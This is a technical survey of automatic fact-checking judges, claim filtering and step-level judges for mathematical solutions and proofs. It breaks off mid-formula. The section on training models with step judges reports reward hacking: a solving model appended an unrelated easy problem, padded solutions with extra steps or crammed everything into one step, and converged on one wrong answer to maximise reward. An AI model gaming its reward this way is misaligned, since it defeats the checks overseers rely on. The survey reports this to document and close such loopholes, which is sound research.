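In 2024, Wei and colleagues released SAFE, which checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references, removes claims it considers irrelevant, and runs several searches for each remaining claim.

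Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracted trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number" and personal ones such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". SAFE also turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, and its relevance check removed some claims worth checking. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state that a search could plausibly confirm or refute. It uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

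VeriScore also takes omissions into account, using a measure that it adopted from SAFE. If an answer has N claims, S of them supported, and a complete answer should have K supported claims, then

precision P = S / N,

recall R = min(S / K, 1),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An answer with 17 of its 20 claims supported has a precision of 0.85. If the target is 34 supported facts, its recall is 17/34 = 0.50 and its F1 is 0.63. A longer answer with 34 of its 50 claims supported has a precision of only 0.68, but its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.81, so it ranks higher despite having 16 unsupported claims instead of three. This makes F1 a bad measure for questions that deserve a short reply.

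The value of K also depends on the models in the comparison. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the models' answers, so adding wordier models can lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims. This lowers K and so raises recall, which means VeriScore results from different papers may not be comparable.

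### Splitting and searching in newer systems

Language models now split most text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misrepresented the original answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model had missed three others. Research findings seem to be harder to extract. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), an automatic extractor missed 14% of the claims that a person identified.

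Some sentences are also hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm that he won and that he had this reputation without showing that the win strengthened it. Leaving the sentence whole preserves its meaning but makes a search less likely to find a passage that supports all of it.

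Searching separately for every claim is slow, so newer systems search less. In *EAVer* (2026), one model splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each, and groups claims about the same person or thing. It searches for evidence on a group only if its confidence in at least one claim is medium or low, so if it is confidently wrong about every claim in a group, it won't find the evidence that would correct them. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, also skips some searches, but when it does search, it reads longer passages because short snippets often leave out the relevant detail. One of the pipelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each claim.

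### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no evidence does not show that a claim is false. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and left 42% undecided. Like many grounding judges, VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported". Anyone who read that label as "false" would conclude that 45% of the claims were wrong.

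One undecided claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period. A historian might find the answer in a specialist book, but a judge that reads only search snippets probably won't.

*CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge not to treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and provides a separate label for insufficient material. The judge also gives one verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether all the evidence does.

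Some evaluators use the opposite convention to VeriScore's. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked fact-checkers to label a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise. Applied to the same search results, this rule would count 97% of Song and colleagues' claims as true. Neither 55% nor 97% is a good estimate of the share that were actually true, so a judge should report the undecided share separately.

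### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Wilde and colleagues built their judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The judge can search the web, and it receives a claim, the question and answer the claim came from, and the date of the answer. The date matters because a claim about a current office-holder, for example, may have been correct when the model wrote it, even if it is now out of date.

Experts with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 claims from answers to political questions, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. Agreement between the experts was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). They mostly agreed about the facts but differed on how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covered enough states.

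The judge's F1, averaged over true and false claims, was 0.69. It was much better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, and it rejected too many claims that the experts had accepted. However, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were either correct or involved a real ambiguity. In one case, an answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review covered only claims that the judge had questioned, so it could not find false claims that both the judge and the experts had missed.

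Rejecting too many true claims causes more trouble in ordinary use than in this test, where 20% of the claims were false. Wilde and colleagues used the judge to estimate that 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims and 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's were false. At such low rates, true claims that the judge wrongly rejected could account for much of either figure. GPT-5.5 was also part of the judge, so it may have repeated its own mistakes when assessing its answers.

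### Testing the stages separately

An accurate final verdict does not show which stages of the pipeline worked. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 general-purpose models on 400 complex claims. Each model split a claim into parts, extracted evidence from a search result, and gave a verdict with reasons. Four judge models then compared the models' outputs in pairs at each stage.

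Lin and colleagues converted these comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. If two models have ratings Rₐ and R_b, the chance that a judge prefers the output of model a is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400)).

A lead of 222 points, for example, means winning about 78% of comparisons. The table shows some of the ratings, together with the share of final verdicts that were correct.

| Model | Splitting | Evidence | Soundness of reasons | Correct verdicts |
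|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1293 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1132 | 55.1% |
| o4-mini | 1081 | 1130 | 1097 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1082 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1051 | 1042 | 1053 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 916 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 919 | 34.7% |

o3 came first at every stage, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick was right more often than DeepSeek-R1 despite much lower ratings. The judges may have preferred detailed evidence and well-argued reasons even when these led to a wrong verdict. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel of judges matched human choices 75% of the time, while o4-mini alone matched them 85% of the time.

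The program searched once for the whole claim and gave the model only the title and snippet of the top result. The evidence ratings therefore show how well a model used a small amount of text, not how well it would search. A fuller search might have produced more correct verdicts.

Lin and colleagues also took 85 claims that every model had judged correctly and used o4-mini to reverse their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. A model that has found good evidence about a claim should usually judge its opposite correctly too. The claims came from public datasets, so some of the original verdicts may have come from memory. Some of the automatic reversals may also have been faulty.

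### Judging long research reports

AI research agents write reports that can contain hundreds of claims, many of which combine several sources. Checking the citations is not enough because, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out, many claims have none, and a cited source can support a claim and still be wrong. The paper's judge therefore searches for outside evidence on the statements in a report, whether or not they have citations.

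Even specialists find these reports difficult to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and Huang and colleagues had inserted errors into 120 of these 143 claims. The specialists judged 60.8% of them correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the faulty ones.

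Specialists did much better when they could review a model's verdict and evidence. In the first round of reviews, the model corrected a specialist's mistake on 22.4% of the test claims, and on 2.8% it misled a specialist who had been right. After three rounds with increasingly capable systems, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

Huang and colleagues also built a judge called DeepFact-Eval. It uses the whole report as context for a claim, generates several search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The table compares it with other judges, all using GPT-4.1 except where stated. The flaw detection rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

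| Judge | Accuracy | Valid acceptance rate | Flaw detection rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 77% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 80% | – |

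SAFE and VeriScore caught about as many faulty claims as DeepFact-Eval did, but they rejected most of the sound ones. They rely on search snippets, which rarely contain enough to support a specialised claim, and they often default to "unsupported" when retrieval fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, instead tended to accept a claim if it found documents on the same topic.

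Checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 at $1.16 per claim, or about $63 if the judge checked ten claims at a time. Batching lowers accuracy by only seven points, but the judge misses almost twice as many faulty claims, so batching is better for a first screening than for a final check.

The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because specialists produced the final labels partly by reviewing its verdicts. Its results on datasets with independent labels are therefore useful evidence. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, concluded that most came from faulty or ambiguous labels, and raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%.

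### Outdated, conflicting and unreliable pages

A judge can find the right page and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about facts that change quickly. The models answered questions rather than judging claims, but a judge that searches has to resolve the same conflicts between sources.

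GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly without searching and 70.1% with OpenAI's built-in search. With three other search tools, it scored 36% to 43%, so a search tool poorly matched to the model can lower its accuracy.

To find out where the failures occurred, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the model had retrieved the necessary evidence. They then gave it only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, added the other pages back. Among the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 89% involved a mistake after retrieval, 28% involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence, and some involved both. Most mistakes after retrieval occurred because other pages distracted the model from the correct evidence.

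A second experiment used fixed sets of pages to compare different distractions.

| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-topic pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With republished and fabricated pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages with website addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

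The off-topic pages answered a slightly different question, for example giving a US figure when the question was about the whole world. Many were newer than the correct page, so choosing the latest one did not work. The republished pages had old information under a new date, and the fabricated ones were copies of correct pages with names changed. The number and length of the distracting pages were similar throughout, so the drop came mainly from their content.

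The models relied heavily on dates and website names. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of correct pages with those of fabricated or republished pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The experiment's unreliable sites had suspicious names such as totally-real-news.info, and unreliable sites on the real web are often harder to recognise.

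Having a model assess every page before answering improved its accuracy when some pages contained deliberate falsehoods. With website addresses visible, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6%. But the step slightly reduced accuracy when the only distractions were outdated pages.

Counting how many pages agree with a claim is a weak check, because ten sites that copied the same false story provide only one piece of evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instructs its judge to search the web before calling a document false, so that the judge does not reject a claim merely because it is unfamiliar. But the instructions also tell the judge to prefer "real" if it finds a real source that supports the claim. A false claim could therefore pass once a genuine website had repeated it. To avoid this, a judge needs to trace a claim to its original source and check when that source was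 published.

Reference labels become outdated too. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the annotation errors in their data arose because the facts or the source pages had changed. A judge with up-to-date evidence would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with an outdated label.

### Choosing which claims to keep

An operator can remove doubtful claims from an answer before the user sees it by scoring each claim and dropping those that score below a threshold. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set this threshold so that a chosen share of future answers, such as 90%, should contain no unsupported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested this method on answers that required up to three rounds of retrieval.

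They score a claim c in an answer to question x as

R(c) = max(0, the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) for any retrieved document d),

where sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. If a document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, it gives the claim a score of 0.72.

The next step is to find, for each labelled answer, the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. Suppose an answer has supported claims with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and an unsupported claim with a score of 0.6. The threshold must be just above 0.6, which also removes the supported claim at 0.5.

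With n labelled answers and a tolerated failure rate of α, the standard method sorts the answers' thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time. For a 90% target, the position is 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so the method uses the 28th threshold. A new answer's threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 31 positions among the others, so the chance that the 28th is high enough is 28/31, or about 90%. For a 95% target, the method needs the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one difficult answer determines how strictly it filters all the others.

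This reasoning assumes that the new answers are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of questions and sources. A threshold based on trivia questions offers no guarantee for medical ones, and a change in the search results could also invalidate the guarantee. Because the guarantee covers the average over all answers, the method could fail often on one subject and rarely on another. The reasoning also assumes that the labels are correct. Rehman and Yeh took their labels from the same model that wrote the answers, so their results depend on that model correctly identifying its own unsupported claims.

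The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering with a 90% target raised this to between 89% and 91%, but kept only 20% to 60% of the claims. A 95% target raised it to between 96% and 97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

Many of the filtered answers were empty. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o-mini met the 95% target with a success rate of 96.4%, but 90% of its answers were empty. Only 72% of the remaining answers were fully supported.

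The filter probably removes so much because its score measures how closely a claim matches the subject of a page, not whether the claim is true. The false claim that Aage Bohr won his prize in 1970 scores almost as high against a page about the prize as the correct claim would. Removing such errors requires a high threshold, which also removes many true claims. A score that separated true claims from false ones more clearly would meet the same target with a lower threshold and fewer empty answers.

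## Checking mathematical solutions step by step

A judge can check much of a mathematical solution without searching for outside information, by comparing each step with the problem and the steps before it. The check that takes the least work compares only the final answer with a known one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this comparison lets developers evaluate huge numbers of solutions without a person inspecting each one.

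### Comparing final answers

The simplest program looks for the answer in a fixed place, such as after the words "The answer is", and compares it with the reference character by character. If the reference is "1/2", the program rejects "2/4" and "x = 1/2". A better program converts both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero, so it accepts x² + x when the reference is x(x + 1). It still needs rules for units, intervals, rounding and answers with several parts. The audit cited by Gupta and Joshi showed that such programs can still reject many correct answers.

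Trained answer-matchers, such as xVerify and CompassVerifier (both released in 2025), replace these rules with a language model. The model receives the problem, the reference answer and a solution, finds the solution's final answer, and gives a verdict on whether the two answers are equivalent. Developers fine-tune it on other models' solutions, each paired with the correct verdict. Because the model receives the problem, it can accept "3.14" for π when the problem asks for two decimal places and reject it when the problem asks for an exact value. CompassVerifier has a third verdict for unusable responses, such as those that stop before reaching an answer.

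An answer-matcher checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a method that fails for most fractions. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in solutions written by 12 open-weight models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both with olympiad-level problems). On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, about half the solutions rewarded by an answer-matcher would therefore have contained an error, though newer models may make fewer errors on these problems.

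### Scoring each step

A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. One problem in the experts' collection is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The first step of the solution correctly recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, and the second correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. The third step uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. A good process reward model would give the first two steps high scores and the third a low one.

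The right score for later steps is less clear, because a step can apply a valid rule to a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the solution so far instead of the individual step. Once a partial solution is labelled wrong, every longer version of it is wrong too.

Training usually minimises a quantity called binary cross-entropy, which Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, write as

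L = −(1/N) Σ [rᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where N is the number of steps, pᵢ is the model's score for step i and rᵢ is its label. A score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum if the step is correct (r = 1) and 3.00 if it is wrong (r = 0). The label can also be a fraction, known as a soft label. If r is 0.375, a score of 0.9 adds 1.48, while a score of 0.375 adds 0.66, the lowest possible amount. Training therefore pushes each score towards its label.

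To judge the whole solution, a developer has to combine the step scores. Suppose solution A has scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, while solution B scores 0.78 on all four steps.

| Method | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.78 | B |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.37 | B |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | A |

Averaging lets three good steps hide a bad one, although Lee and colleagues use it to choose between solutions. The minimum is more suitable when one wrong step invalidates everything that follows. The product has a clear meaning in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), where each score is the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are. The probability that the first error is in step j is then

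p₁ × p₂ × … × pⱼ₋₁ × (1 − pⱼ).

For solution A, the probability that the first error is in step 3 is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.56, and the probability of no error is the product of all the step scores, 0.34. This product penalises long solutions. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.97 has a product of only 0.54.

### How ProcessBench scores a judge

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions labelled by their experts. For each solution, a judge must name the first wrong step or state that there is no error. Three experts initially labelled each solution using a reference solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions this way, so the most debatable cases are missing.

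The score is

F1 = 2EC / (E + C),

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and C is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Despite its name, this is different from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. A judge that accepts everything has a C of 100% and an E of 0%, so it scores 0. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones, which gives it an F1 of 43.0%.

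A judge that names step 4 when the error is in step 3 gets no credit, even though it was right to reject the solution. A judge with a low score may therefore still be useful for deciding which solutions to accept. When a process reward model gives only scores, the evaluator has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems. This may have lowered some models' results on the harder ones.

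### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels that people assigned to individual steps in models' solutions. It covers only about 12,000 problems, and extending it to harder mathematics would require annotators who can follow the solutions.

Math-Shepherd, from the same year, replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. A model starts from a given step and completes the solution several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's label is

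r = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / (all continuations).

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375. The method needs a known answer for each problem but no human judgement of the steps.

This label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a $40 jacket is reduced by 25% and delivery costs $5. A solution begins by stating that the discount is $8, when it should be $10. If six of eight continuations recalculate the discount and reach the correct total of $35, the wrong step gets a label of 0.75. Stronger models repair more mistakes, so wrong steps may get even higher labels. On a hard problem, a correct first step can get a label of 0 because no continuation reaches the correct answer.

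Zheng and colleagues raise the related problem that the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations and may not suit solutions by other models. The Math-Shepherd judge scored 31.5% on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5% for a judge of the same size trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K judge started from a model specialised in mathematics, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPRM* that models often explore a doubtful idea and then correct it, and that a judge that sees only the earlier steps may mistake that idea for the first error. They also give their judge the later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In one analysis, adding the later steps reduced the share of solutions in which the judge named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. However, the judge can assess an unfinished solution only after a model completes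 it, which takes extra computation.

### Replacing annotators with computation

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) created step labels without human annotators or known answers. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the researchers then randomly chose one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter judge on the chosen checks.

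| Source of the labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9% |
| One check, followed by a critique and revision of it | 65.8% |
| One check, with the correct final answer supplied | 66.4% |
| Majority vote on each step over 16 checks | 67.5% |

Voting did slightly better than supplying the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biased Qwen3-32B, which tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. A reference answer can therefore help a judge assess the final answer but make its verdicts on individual steps worse.

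They also labelled 788 steps by hand. A single check matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and the majority vote of 16 checks matched on 89%. If the checks had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, voting would have raised agreement to about 98%. The checks must therefore share many of their mistakes, and more voting would not remove those.

Lee and colleagues save computation by not generating continuations. They measure how much a step s changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer A of a question q, compared with several plausible wrong answers W:

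score = log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − average of log [p(W | q, s) / p(W | q)].

Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the probability of the only wrong answer in the comparison from 0.2 to 0.1. Its score is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.79. The developers then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as labels. The method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations per step.

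Judges trained on the same 80,000 solutions scored 34.6% with labels from the new method and 27.7% with labels from sampled continuations. Using sampled continuations for only the first step, where the new method's scores were noisy, raised the result to 36.8%. These scores are still low, and the new method shares the basic weakness of sampling, which is that an invalid step can make the correct answer more likely.

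Gadetsky and colleagues train a judge without human labels or known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to each pattern of signs. They then train the judge to choose the most probable position for the first error, using several solutions together for comparison. The judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the original model's probabilities applied to one solution at a time. The method needs a safeguard, however, because the original model can assign a high probability to every solution in a group having its first error in the same place.

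A formal proof checker can also supply labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean. They labelled each English step with Lean's result on its formal version, and the trained judge needs only the English. But a formal step can fail because of how the model wrote it, even when the mathematics is correct. In an audit of 47 proofs that the method had labelled as wrong, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20. The researchers then removed the types of failure that most often caused this, although some mislabelled steps remain.

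The choice of problems still matters with all of these methods. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), 20,000 examples of artificial symbolic reasoning raised a model's ProcessBench score from 4.1% to only 19.2%.

### Scores and written critiques

The original kind of process reward model scores each step of a solution without generating any text. Gadetsky and colleagues, for example, place a special marker after each step, and a small added network converts the model's internal state at that marker into a score. This method scores every step in one pass through the solution. Other judges write a critique of each step before giving a verdict, and some also run code to check calculations.

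A critique gives the judge a chance to redo a calculation, and shows a user what it thinks is wrong. The judge that Zhang and colleagues trained asks four questions about each step:

- Is it consistent with the earlier steps?
- Do the later steps use it reasonably?
- Does it still serve the original problem?
- Are its logic and calculations correct?

Critiques do not always improve the verdict. Rahman and colleagues trained one judge to give a one-word verdict on each step and another to explain each verdict before giving it. On ProcessBench, the judge without explanations scored 67.5% and the one with explanations 65.7%. However, the judge that explained its verdicts worked better as the reward for training a model to solve problems. The model trained with it averaged 47.4% accuracy across six test sets, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the other judge.

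A verifier may also, in effect, reach its decision before it writes its explanation. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong calculation in its critique and approved the step. In another case, it treated a minor presentation issue as an error.

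Zhou and colleagues found that a judge model's internal state at the paragraph break before a critique indicates whether it will tend to accept or reject the step. Changing this state makes the judge stricter or more lenient without further training. Making the judge stricter everywhere finds more errors but also rejects more correct solutions, so their method first estimates whether a solution is likely to be correct, then chooses whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient. The method was about as accurate as running a judge several times and taking a vote, and used between a seventh and a quarter of the computation.

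### Specialised and general-purpose judges on ProcessBench

The table combines results from several studies. The general-purpose models were prompted to act as judges, and the others were trained as judges unless otherwise stated.

| Judge | ProcessBench F1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 31.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
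| GPT-4o | 61.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| o1-mini | 87.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ScalePRM, 14 billion parameters | 67.5% | Rahman and colleagues |
| GPRM, 4 billion parameters | 74.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 75.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, no training as a judge | 74.3% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
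| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |

The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on PRM800K came within two points of the best Claude model and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. Much of its ability came from its base model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 74.3% before any training as a judge, the same as the GPRM judge of that size. Zhou and colleagues argue that specialised judges quickly become outdated for this reason. Developers can spend heavily on step labels for one generation of models, and the next generation can do as well without them.

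Surprisingly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, has the highest score, perhaps because the studies used different instructions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required a label for every step and counted a response as wrong if their program could not read it, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked only for the position of the first error. Small differences in score are also less meaningful because the experts who labelled the solutions often disagreed. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts all agreed in only 47.8% of cases. A judge also loses points if it finds a real error at an earlier step than the one the experts marked.

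A reference solution may help with the remaining errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked 200 solutions from GSM8K and MATH, given a correct solution and answer for each problem. The model located 85 of 100 first errors exactly and accepted 97 of 100 correct solutions, for an F1 of 90.6%. GSM8K and MATH are the two easier parts of ProcessBench, so this result is not comparable with the averages in the table.

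The specialised judges do much worse on harder mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require an argument instead of a short answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% on ProcessBench but only 37.3% on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model with about a fifth of the parameters, did equally well, and GPT-5 scored 69.7%. The weaker judges approved almost every step.

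Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a similar gap when judges only had to decide whether each of these solutions was entirely correct. The small judge trained on PRM800K had a balanced accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 81% to 86% for the four general-purpose models. Training the same model on Lean's labels instead of PRM800K raised its balanced accuracy to 72.8% but lowered its ProcessBench score from 83.0% to 74.9%. Developers should therefore choose labels from the kind of mathematics the judge will check.

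The computation needed to run a judge depends on both its size and how much text it generates. Voting over eight critiques requires generating about eight times as much text as writing one. A small trained judge uses far less computation than a frontier model and achieves most of its accuracy on routine competition problems, but it misses many more errors in olympiad arguments.

### Choosing solutions and training models

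Developers often use a judge to choose the best of several solutions to the same problem. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models judge their own solutions, and found that scores given to one solution at a time were not reliably comparable. Comparing solutions in pairs improved results by up to 10% on mathematics and programming tests, with the same total number of model calls. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so their method runs a tournament of at most 48 calls that concentrates on solutions with similar results.

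A step judge can also provide the reward for training a model to solve problems. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a model trained with rewards from the judge that explained its verdicts averaged 47.4% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers. They got this result only after closing several loopholes.

In one run, the solving model learned to end its response with an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judge approved the solution to that problem, and the model's accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

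Another reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the judge approved. A solution with one wrong step out of five would earn 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 from this part. Splitting the correct work into 19 steps would raise that to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 without improving the solution. The model learned to do this, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. Under a third reward, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the model put whole solutions into a single step.

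Rewarding the solving model for agreement among its own answers was no safer. After about 150 rounds of training, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Gadetsky and colleagues found that their judge, trained without labels, was harder to exploit than one trained on human labels for the same solutions, but it could still be exploited.

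## Grading complete mathematical proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so a judge has no final answer to match. Finding the first wrong step, as judges do on ProcessBench, is not enough either, because the first error in a proof may be harmless. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 contains a sign error that a reader could easily correct, so a judge that stopped there would reject the proof for the wrong reason. The proof fails at step 9, which treats the calculation's only candidate as the shortest curve without first proving that a shortest curve exists.

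A proof can also fail without containing a wrong step. For example, a proof that a whole number is even exactly when its square is even must prove both directions. If it proves only one, every line may be correct, and a judge can find the flaw only by comparing the whole argument with the statement to be proved.

People and models write most proofs in ordinary prose, which formal proof checkers cannot read. Developers therefore train or prompt language models to grade these proofs.

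### Checking the verifier's reasons

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0.

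The verifier receives the problem, the proof and these criteria, but no reference solution. It lists any faults and then gives a score. Its reward in training was

R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

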